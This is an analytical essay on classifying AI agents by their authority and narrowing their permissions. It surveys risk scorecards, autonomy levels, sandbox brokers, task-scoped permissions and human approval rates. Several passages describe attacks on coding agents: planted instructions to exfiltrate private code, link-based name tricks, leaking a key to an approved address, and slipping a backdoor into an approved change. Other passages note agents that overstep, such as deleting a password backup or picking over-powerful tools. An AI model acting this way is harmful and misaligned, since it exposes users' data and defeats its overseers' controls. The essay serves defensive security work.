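At the start, rights could apparently pass only from the assistant to the payout agent, but the folder lets them pass back. Snyder's theorem makes it possible to predict this without finding the steps. One program can acquire another's right if a chain of take or grant arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point, provided every node in the chain is an active program. A computer can check for such a chain in time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows, so even a company with thousands of agents could repeat the check after every change. If the shop deletes the arrow between the assistant and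 the payout agent before they start, the assistant can never acquire the right to pay.

Snyder also distinguishes sharing from theft, in which a program acquires a right that no original owner grants to anyone. The assistant can't steal the right to pay, because step 3 needs the payout agent's help and the assistant can't obtain a take right over that agent. By Snyder's method, the minimum number of conspirators here is two, the assistant and the payout agent. These measures could refine a classification. An agent that can steal a right deserves a higher class than one that must persuade the right's owner, and how easily the owner is persuaded may depend on the owner's underlying model.

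The take-grant model leaves out limits such as 200 euros per refund or an expiry at noon. A deployer whose real rules are stricter than the model's can ignore those limits and still get a valid upper bound on which rights an agent could acquire. But the bound doesn't cover what one agent does with its own rights at another's request. For example, the payout agent may refuse to share its right and still pay whoever the assistant names in a message.

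### Agents that approve what they cannot read

An agent can also control access to data it can't see. Suppose the shop has an agent that can't open the customer database but approves other agents' requests to do so. A review of its permissions would show no access to customer data. Parisel calls this gatekeeping and argues that least authority doesn't account for it, because that principle is usually applied to one identity's direct permissions. Parisel proposes a complementary principle, "least autonomy", which covers the authority that arises when an agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.

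The analysis starts with a graph of which agents may influence which others. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel counts messages in both directions, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, which may contain planted instructions. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach through the graph.

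To keep the graph manageable, Parisel includes a connection only if the agents' actions are far enough apart in the company. The distance between actions on two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1),

where F is between 1 and 2 and reflects how sensitive the resources are, and D is the depth of the smallest department that contains both. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering belong to the same division, at depth 1. With F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. For resources in different divisions, D is 0 and the distance is 0.875. The example includes connections of 0.219 or more and allows each agent a maximum distance of 0.5 between any two actions within its effective autonomy.

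The method looks for three dangerous arrangements: an approver can influence the agent whose access it approves, an agent that requests access can influence its approver, or influence can connect areas that the company has decided to keep apart. In one of Parisel's cases, an agent writes evidence into a queue, and a second agent reads it and decides whether to release something to the first. Both agents stay well within the limit of 0.5, so checking them separately finds nothing wrong. The analysis flags the pair because the requester supplies the evidence for its own request. The shop would have the same problem if a supervising agent approved large refunds based on the refund assistant's summaries.

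Meta's rule is less clear in this case. The approving agent reads requests that an attacker might have influenced, and its decisions change what others can do, but it has sensitive access only if the shop counts the approval system as sensitive. Ayzenberg's broad definition suggests the shop should.

But Parisel's distance threshold can miss risky connections within a single domain. Two agents whose actions all fall within finance have a maximum distance of about 0.055, so the example's graph would leave out their connection, even if one approved the other's payments. Lowering the threshold would include them, along with many harmless pairs. The formula also gives a distance of zero to any two actions on the same resource, such as reading a database and deleting it, a limitation that Parisel acknowledges. A company using the method must supply the thresholds, the sensitivity labels and a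 record of who can approve what. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many of its warnings would be useful in a real one.

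## Scorecards and autonomy levels for agents

A company that wants a single risk label for each agent has to decide whether permission to read all the email is riskier than permission to spend 200 euros. Several published schemes make such decisions in advance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes one of the most detailed, which sorts agents into three tiers.

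Three agents make useful test cases. The refund assistant pays up to 200 euros without approval. A research agent searches the public web, writes a report for its user and can't change anything else. A coding agent edits a project and runs commands under a developer's account. It asks the developer before running a command its settings don't allow.

### Twelve scores and one tier

In ARC, the assessor first checks a system for six properties to decide whether it counts as an agent. A system with a goal, perception and the power to act has minimal agency. It is fully agentic if it also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. The result doesn't affect the tier. Liu and colleagues include the screen because people who misjudge whether a tool is an agent run into compliance problems later.

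The assessor then picks one of five autonomy levels from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The levels range from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The essay argues that autonomy is a design decision, so developers needn't increase it just because models become more capable.

The rubric consists mostly of twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. The last three columns apply its wording to the test cases.

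| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Refund | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full power to execute transactions | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 3 | 1 | 2 |
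| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines data across sessions or by inference | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | External or multi-tool routes out | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | 23 | 21 | 26 |
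| **Average** | | 1.92 | 1.75 | 2.17 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The refund assistant sees customers' names and addresses, which a European assessor might well call regulated data and score as 3.

Action authority, system reach, control authority, data sensitivity and data egress describe what the agent may reach and do, so they come closest to granted authority. Autonomy belongs with them when it refers to whether someone must approve each action. Decision scope, blast radius and reversibility concern the consequences, while temporal coupling, persistence and aggregation mostly concern how the system works. None of the dimensions measures the model's ability, so replacing the model with a stronger one doesn't change the tier.

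An agent is in Tier 3 if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is in Tier 1 if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. The average can't help to separate the lower two tiers, though Liu and colleagues say it does, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out Tier 1. Apart from a provision for borderline cases at L3 and L4, the tier equals the highest score, with L5 counting as a 3.

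Liu and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that low risks elsewhere shouldn't offset a single high one. That is reasonable for a hospital tool that only gives advice but has access to patients' records, since an average would hide the risk of that access. But the rule also puts many different agents in the same tier. All three test cases are in Tier 3, for different reasons. None of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score is in Tier 1. Even an autocomplete tool for programmers, whose expected tier in ARC's own list of deployment models is Tier 1, is in Tier 2 because it keeps session memory and has access to internal code.

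The worked examples also depart from the rubric. The typical transaction agent, which handles purchases, payments and claims, scores 1 for action authority and so falls in Tier 2, although full power to execute transactions scores 3 in the rubric. Customer service agents that resolve tickets on their own count as autonomous agents, which are in Tier 3. The refund assistant fits both descriptions. Deep research agents also count as autonomous, so a company that classified by type could put the research agent in Tier 3 and the refund assistant in Tier 2. Liu and colleagues advise assessing each system instead of relying on its type, and these examples support that advice.

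Under ARC, a system of several agents takes the highest tier of any member. This rule misses the harmful combinations from the previous section. If two Tier 2 agents together allow something that neither allows alone, the pair is still rated Tier 2.

### Allowed autonomy and ability

A second approach keeps permission and ability, which it calls "capability", on separate scales. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They developed it at ExxonMobil by extending a review process for AI projects that the company had run for two years.

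| Ability | What the system can do | Allowed autonomy | What the organization permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Return a result when called | A1 | Single tasks that a person starts |
| C2 | Reason and help people decide | A2 | Advice, with people taking all actions |
| C3 | Plan and use tools for a set task | A3 | Actions under supervision |
| C4 | Carry out open-ended work towards a goal | A4 | Actions within preset limits, without step-by-step approval |
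| C5 | Run whole operations independently | A5 | Operations under policies that people set |

Reviewers first assess the system's ability, which sets the highest autonomy level they may allow. For example, a C4 system can have any level up to A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at the highest allowed level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

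In the main example, a user asks an agent to "find and fix data gaps" in a company's drilling data. A supervising agent sends the request to one sub-agent that detects gaps, then to another that reads logs to find the cause, and finally to a third that starts a backfill, a job that fills in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate each sub-agent C3 but the whole system C4, because the sub-agents together can pursue an open-ended goal.

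The company deploys the agent at A3, one level below what its ability would permit. An unsupervised backfill could corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce errors nobody notices, or waste computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The supervising agent also passes the user's identity to the tools, which should make it harder for users to gain rights they don't have. The company could move the agent down to A2 without reassessing its ability, and it would then only recommend repairs.

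At A3, actions must have human approval, be reversible, or have some other limit on the damage they can do. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled project as reversible, but not commands to a chemical plant. They also call the data agent's repairs reversible, which may be true of a single backfill but is harder to believe once unnoticed errors have spread to other systems. A second ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers interpret reports from oil fields, is capable enough for A3 but only gives advice, and a bad decision about equipment already down a well is hard to undo.

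This scheme may give a more able system more freedom, because ability here means competence at the job, whereas laws that classify models apply more scrutiny to more able ones. Both approaches can be right, since a model that is better at repairing databases may also be better at breaking into them, but a single scale for ability can't represent both effects.

The refund assistant is at A4, because it pays refunds within fixed limits without anyone approving each one. The coding agent is at A3 if the developer approves any action that can't be undone. The research agent is at A2, because it only produces analysis, even though its skill at planning and writing a report would put it at C4.

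| Agent | ARC tier | ARC average | ARC tier by type of agent | Allowed autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | 3 | 1.92 | 2 or 3 | A4 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 2.17 | 2 or 3 | A3 |
| Research agent | 3 | 1.75 | 3 | A2 |

ARC's average and the autonomy levels both rank the research agent last, but they differ on which agent ranks first. ARC's average gives more weight to reach, so the coding agent ranks first because it has more ways to do damage. The autonomy levels give more weight to supervision, so the refund assistant ranks first. It can do little except pay refunds, but it does so alone, while a person watches the coding agent more closely. The official ARC tier is the same for all three agents. Neither the refund assistant's permissions nor the coding agent's contain the other's, and Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*,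 likewise treats authority as only a partial order.

### Access, permission and reversibility

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, concerns events in which an AI system causes great damage and people can contain it only with difficulty, or not at all. The playbook doesn't score agents. Stix and colleagues think a framework based on models' abilities would be ideal, but they found no agreement on which abilities could lead to such an event, what skills those abilities consist of, or how strong they would have to be. Researchers also don't know how to account for several abilities acting together.

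They therefore look at three things outside the model:

- **Deployment context** is the use together with the setting. A system that transcribes old military documents poses a different risk from one that helps to select targets, though both work for the military.
- **Affordances** are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are what the system may do with its affordances. It might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them.

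For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend checking whether the task requires it, considering every action it would make possible, and using permissions to limit it. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords could give itself more computing power or privileges. They would refuse a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the safeguards.

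If an agent's password lets it publish, publishing is within its effective authority even if its developers have told it not to. Likewise, if the 200-euro refund limit appears only in the assistant's instructions, larger refunds are still within its effective authority.

Stix and colleagues expect the approach to become less effective over time. Strict limits make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to relax them. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody foresees. Setting ability aside is therefore a practical choice for now, and nothing in the playbook suggests that ability doesn't matter.

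Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced government guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. Its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the guidance as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

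IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in deciding how to act. It then lists factors that affect the impact and likelihood of a failure. Impact depends on the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether the agent can write as well as read, how many different actions it can take, and whether people can reverse them. Likelihood depends on factors such as autonomy and task complexity. Access to outside systems is on both lists because an agent can leak data to them and read planted instructions from them. So the research agent can still cause harm even though it only reads. Neither list includes the ability of the underlying model, although IMDA says its lists aren't exhaustive.

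IMDA recommends giving agents only the tool access they need and enforcing the limits in software where possible. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should block the call rather than rely on an instruction in the prompt. An agent's rights should generally expire, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA also recommends that agents generally not be able to transfer their rights, which would rule out most uses of the delegation tokens described earlier.

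IMDA illustrates reversibility with two agents. One schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, and the other emails people outside the company, which is harder to undo. Actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract, are also hard to reverse. IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions such as payments, so a shop that followed the guidance closely would probably have someone approve the assistant's refunds.

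One of IMDA's case studies shows how hard it can be to judge reversibility. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now closes 60% of tickets without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings.

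Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the first group, as low in severity and fully reversible. The failure at Meta casts doubt on this, because an administrator can reset a password again but can't undo what an intruder read or sent in the meantime. Dayos's agent asks the user to confirm its proposed solution, which gives no protection if the user is the intruder. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, which may be too late. Still, Dayos classifies actions instead of whole agents, which avoids giving one label to an agent that does both trivial and dangerous work.

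### When more authority means a lower level

The first section set three tests for a classification: adding authority should never lower the class, the class should be computable before deployment, and higher classes should mean more or worse harm.

ARC passes the first test if the assessor scores the agent itself rather than its type, because a new permission can raise a score but can't lower it. But passing means little for agents already in Tier 3, the highest tier. The research agent could gain the coding agent's command line and the refund assistant's payment key and still be in Tier 3.

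The allowed autonomy levels fail the first test if someone reads them as risk ratings. Suppose the shop raises the refund limit from 200 euros to 20,000. Because the assistant now has more authority, reviewers decide that it can no longer act alone and lower it from A4 to A3. A low level can therefore mean either that an agent is harmless or that its work is so dangerous that it may only give advice, as with the oil wells. The levels are decisions about supervision, and a classification would also have to record what each agent can reach. Zheng and colleagues don't present the levels as risk ratings, so this limits their use but isn't a mistake in the scheme.

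The playbook grades loss-of-control events by severity and persistence, but it sorts deployments only into high-stakes and other. Adding a tool shouldn't move a deployment out of the high-stakes category, but the playbook has no finer ranking to test. IMDA lists factors without a formula, so a new tool's effect on the risk rating depends on how each company combines them.

A deployer can apply all four schemes before an agent starts work, but an outsider would struggle to reproduce an ExxonMobil level because the decisive question about acceptable risk depends on the company's internal questionnaire. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ARC result describes an agent only at the time of assessment, and they recommend repeating the assessment after significant changes. An agent that saves broad approvals could need reassessment after its first task.

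Software can help keep the record current. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard file that lists an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. Dutta and Moharir made 33 deliberate changes to such files for 13 open-source agents, and their program identified the type of every change. The file can't reveal a right that nobody declared in it.

### Whether assessors agree

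Liu and colleagues admit that different people may score the same agent differently, but they do not report how often this happens. Zheng and colleagues leave the question to future work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for agents, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

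| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How the agents' interactions are organized | 0.67 |
| How people stay involved | 0.65 |
| Environment the system runs in | 0.60 |
| How well people can monitor it | 0.47 |
| Actions the system can take | 0.30 |

Overall kappa was 0.64, which is fairly good. But agreement was lowest on what actions the system can take, the attribute that matters most for a classification by authority. Developers can add their own tools or other toolkits, so one toolkit's code doesn't show everything an agent can do. A complete list of permissions would probably improve agreement, although ten applications are too few to say much about how agreement varies.

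Two studies of related schemes found moderate to good agreement between raters. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates an agent's maturity rather than its risk. Two panels that examined the same evidence gave the same level to 27 of 30 code repositories, with a kappa of 0.79. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one point in 96.7%.

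Under ARC, a one-point difference in a single score can change an agent's tier, whereas it would have little effect in a scheme that averages many scores. Suppose an agent deserves no score above 2, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong 3, which is enough to put the agent in Tier 3, is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

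Even when everyone agrees on the facts, someone has to decide where one risk label ends and the next begins. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 agents from 0 to 100 on autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71, and was the only agent in the "High" band. A second formula ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but they conclude that people still need to calibrate the cut-offs between labels. A company that required extra checks only for "High" agents would apply them only to AutoGPT, although Dutta and Moharir prioritize seven of the 13 for review based on autonomy and the riskiest tool.

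### Whether scores predict incidents

No published evidence shows that agents with higher scores under any of these schemes cause more incidents. Liu and colleagues cite real attacks to justify building ARC, but they don't check whether ARC would have ranked the agents involved above others. They score typical agents rather than specific deployments. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores agents by potential impact, autonomy and a weighted count of their tools. The head of the business line assigns the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it, so the impact score is a judgment about possible harm rather than a record of past incidents. ExxonMobil's two systems are real, but two cases without a comparison can't show that the chosen levels prevented harm.

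The largest set of scores comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 agent actions for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude rated retrieving patients' medical records as riskier (4.4 on average) than autonomous cryptocurrency trading (2.2). Anthropic couldn't tell whether some actions were real or simulated, couldn't follow a customer's agent from one action to the next, and didn't compare the scores with later harm.

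Some components of the scores have better evidence behind them. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, broader saved approvals made attacks more successful with the same model, which supports counting the scope of an agent's permissions. But those experiments don't show whether long-term memory should count as much as the power to make payments, as it does in ARC. To find out, someone would have to score many agents before deployment, record how much work each one did and how much harm it caused, and check whether the scores predicted harm better than a plain list of permissions or the name of the model.

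## Coding agents with a command line: how narrow can permissions be?

To score an agent by its authority, an assessor has to list what it may do. For a coding agent, the list can be very short, because permission to run commands covers nearly everything the developer's account can do. The least authority the agent needs depends on its task, and the developer may not know its later tasks when setting up the agent.

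### One permission, many actions

A refund tool takes an order, an amount and an account, and the shop can limit each of them. A command line takes text and passes it to a shell, a program that interprets the text and can start any other program on the computer. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues complain in *PAuth* that web services let an agent make any transfer when the task implies only one, such as sending $100 to Bob. Permission to run commands is even broader because it also covers copying, deleting, sending and installing.

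Developers often restrict an agent by listing the commands it may run. This works for a simple program that only prints text, but not for Python, which can run any code the agent writes. Even for simpler commands, the software that checks a command may interpret it differently from the shell. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight coding agents in commercial or public use and found that all of them pass the approved text to a system shell, which interprets it again.

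The same command can also have different effects at different times, for example if someone alters a script that the user has already approved. The effect of a browser click likewise depends on the page. Skills, which are written instructions that users install to extend an agent, have the same problem. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

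An assessor can list the files, networks and passwords that an agent's commands can reach, even without being able to list the agent's actions. The operating system can enforce limits on this access for every program the agent starts, so the assessor doesn't need to predict which programs those will be.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much work is possible within a fixed set of permissions by running 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could reach only approved network addresses, and could write only to a small set of folders. Seven tasks became impossible. The other 82 could still be solved, although the researchers had to write new solutions for 32 of them.

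Under this policy, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose by between 16% and 167%. Many of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong answer. A company can therefore restrict an agent substantially without knowing its next task, but the policy is still much broader than least authority because an agent fixing one file can change everything else in the writable folders.

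### Approving a name and approving a file

Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that many attacks on coding agents work because software approves a name and a later step connects that name to something else. For example, a project may contain a file called config.txt that is a link to .env, a file where developers often keep passwords. A rule against opening .env doesn't help if the software checks only the name config.txt.

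Commey finds this gap in five places. Several of them involve git, the program that developers use to record changes to their code.

| What the check covers | What takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A file's path | The file the system opens | A harmless name links to the password file |
| A command's text | What the program does with every option | A git command for viewing changes overwrites git's settings |
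| A project's files | Settings that git finds in them | A planted folder makes git run the attacker's command |
| A file the agent writes | A program that another tool runs later | A code editor runs a planted task when the developer opens the folder |
| A person's approval | The request that finally runs | The agent changes a link after the reviewer has approved it |

Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to replace names with capabilities. Commey's system, ZTAC, keeps the names but doesn't rely on them. The agent runs in a sandbox and can't open the project's files itself. Each request goes to a broker, which is ordinary software outside the sandbox:

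1. The broker follows any links to find the actual file and records the number that the file system uses to identify it.
2. It applies its rules to that file and either allows the request, refuses it, or holds it for a person.
3. When it opens the file, it checks that the number is still the same.

If a person has to approve the request, they see the real file's name. The approval works once, expires after ten minutes, and covers only that file and that exact request. Any program the broker starts for the agent runs in a second sandbox, built from the same rules.

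Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, which assumed the attacker already had complete control of the agent. In the tests of ordinary work, a simulated reviewer approved every request.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Ordinary operations completed | Longer jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| List of allowed commands | 66 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
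| List and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The command sandbox stopped programs from writing outside the project or using the network, but it let them read anything and didn't confine the agent itself. It also stopped none of the eight attacks that left a file for the developer's own tools to run later, because those tools run outside the sandbox. In the two attacks that beat ZTAC, the agent sent a secret key to an approved web address, once encoded and once split in half. Checking the real file or address can't stop this kind of leak, because the agent was allowed to use both.

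Commey wrote both the attacks and the defense, tested them on one small Python project, and imitated commercial sandboxes instead of using the actual products. The flaws that Commey found while building ZTAC are probably better evidence of how hard the problem is. Seven of the eight were mismatches between names and objects, which ZTAC was supposed to prevent. In one of these, a reviewer approved saving a typo fix to the project's history, and the agent then added a backdoor to the set of changes before using the approval.

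ZTAC's restrictions also interfere with developers' work. Three of the seven longer jobs failed because ZTAC doesn't let programs start other programs, restricts the files used to set up a Python environment, and rejects one common way of saving changes with git. Rules about files also can't remove every risk. If the agent's task is to edit a test, the developer will later run that test, and someone has to read it to know whether it is safe.

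### Predicting permissions from the task

When a task is known and has a clear test of success, a developer can find unnecessary permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. The method needs care because a task may have several minimal sets of permissions. For example, if an agent can get a file from either a local copy or the web, it can still do the task after losing one of those permissions, but not both.

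Once a task arrives, software can predict which permissions it will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) makes a good case for this approach. Companies usually give employees permissions by role because choosing them for every task would take too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can choose the permissions before work starts.

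Noyan tested the idea on 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task came with the smallest set of permissions it needed, drawn from a list of 15 that included reading a database and emailing outsiders. An agent gets a permission only if its department may have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no company rule forbids the combination. The classifier is a small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. Its only input is the task description, so text the agent reads later can't change its prediction.

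To measure the remaining risk, Noyan gave each permission one, two or three points according to its danger. The 15 permissions total 31 points.

| Permissions the agent receives | Average points per task | Share of points removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31.00 | 0% |
| Everything its department may have | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Only what the classifier predicts, within the department's limits | 4.85 | 84.4% |

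The last column overstates the system's performance because it also counts needed permissions that the system removed by mistake. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. In 23% of the test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. But only about 0.53 of the 4.85 points of remaining authority were unnecessary.

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a classifier fit for real use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 types. No version of the classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan tried as an alternative, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission at its standard setting, but gave 42% at least one they didn't need.

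The rules against dangerous combinations removed no permissions when the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the same rules blocked 28 of the 90 tasks in the data department. None of those tasks needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. Every department was allowed to read uploaded files, so a rule against combining that permission with web access took web access away from tasks that didn't involve uploaded files. A rule like Meta's therefore interferes less with useful work when agents start with permissions for one task instead of a whole role.

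All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't show how the classifier would handle an attacker who can influence the task description. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments. Noyan thinks improving the list of permissions would help more than improving the classifier. The "read the database" permission covers both harmless and confidential records, and it accounts for 34% of the unnecessary risk points. Permission to run commands would have the same problem, but much worse.

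*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also change the system that releases the software. Agents that share a task may need different permissions, and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) objects that one policy for the whole task can't provide them.

### When the task turns out to need more

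A developer may ask an agent to fix a failing build without knowing which part of the program is broken. The agent then has to investigate before anyone can say what it needs to change. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa conclude in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) that no fixed set of permissions can give a general-purpose agent least authority.

In one example, an assistant connected to GitHub needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one project. With a common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but the next task might be to fix the build, which requires changing code, and the one after that might concern another project.

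Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent start with a small set of rights and draw on a budget for any more. The owner limits which rights it can request. The organization also sets a ceiling, which forbids certain combinations regardless of the budget. In their example, the ceiling is Meta's rule against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and outside effects. Once one of these properties is present, it counts for the rest of the session, even after the right that introduced it has ended.

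Each extra right has a power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

where w is a right's power and h rises above 1 if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to the ceiling. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three forbidden properties and 3 when it has two, and the agent can't buy the third.

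In a simulated build repair, the agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input. The rate for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public project adds an outside effect, so the rate for holding both rights is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then holds both rights for another six before giving them back. The rate for the second six minutes is 14 instead of 12 because this is the agent's second request. The total is 93 units, compared with 240 if it had taken both rights for 20 minutes at the start.

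Rights also end automatically when their time is up or the budget runs out. PORTICO does end rights automatically, but it doesn't charge for them or show the model a price.

The second simulation is of an attack in which planted text tells the agent, while it summarizes public comments, to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private project per minute. The ceiling stops it from publishing anything, however much budget it has. After eight projects, its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The agent's owner then gets a single question about 22 more projects instead of 22 separate questions. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access to all eight projects. By then it has had access to each for between 11 and 18 minutes, which is plenty of time to read them.

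Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, not how much harm it does. They present the simulations as illustrations, with numbers chosen to make the mechanism visible, and nobody has yet tested the scheme on real agents. It is also unclear whether models would save their budget. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

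The scheme does let an assessor calculate in advance a limit on the agent's extra authority that holds whatever the model does. In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. Over an eight-hour day, the agent's extra authority, measured as power multiplied by minutes, can't exceed 600 + 5 × 480 = 3,000 without the owner's approval. But the assessor should still consider every right within the owner's outer limit, since the agent could acquire any of them, subject to the ceiling.

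The guarantee depends on the budget system controlling every route by which the agent can act, which is difficult when the agent has a command line. If the agent finds a password saved on the developer's computer, it can use it without drawing on its budget or passing any check. A coding agent would therefore need a strict sandbox before the budget could limit what it does.

### Models that write their own permission lists

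The model that plans an agent's work may not be able to identify which permissions the work needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026), found that leading models leave out permissions a task needs and include sensitive ones it doesn't.

Yan and colleagues built AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. A model receives the instruction and a description of the computer, then lists the files that the agent should be able to read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers. The researchers also tested whether the permissions on the model's list would let the agent finish the task, and whether they would let an attack succeed.

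Yan and colleagues found that the same permission list could be too narrow in one place and too broad in another, so moving a threshold to make models more or less cautious wouldn't be enough to correct them. When models had more time to reason, each made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Some produced broad lists that exposed sensitive files, and others produced tight lists that made tasks fail.

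Splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first works through the task without executing it and lists everything it might need, then checks whether the task requires each entry and whether the entry is sensitive. For models whose lists had been too restrictive, this raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%. It also made attacks less successful for every model tested.

Noyan's classifier did fairly well at a similar job, perhaps because it chose from 15 broad permissions instead of individual files. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't prove that finer lists cause more mistakes. They do suggest that narrow permissions, which give better protection when correct, are harder to predict than broad ones.

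The instruction may also be too vague for anyone to derive a correct list of permissions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to clean up a folder containing two project files, two pieces of trash and an old backup of passwords. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup, although no attacker was involved. The task required permission to delete files, but the user hadn't said which files mattered, and a person reading only the request couldn't have known for certain.

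### What people catch when an agent asks

When software can't determine the right permissions, it can ask the user. This works only if people examine the requests, and developers using a command-line agent may see a great many. Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study was about. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

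The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic alternative to human approval. Even so, at a catch rate this low, human approval is far from a strong safeguard.

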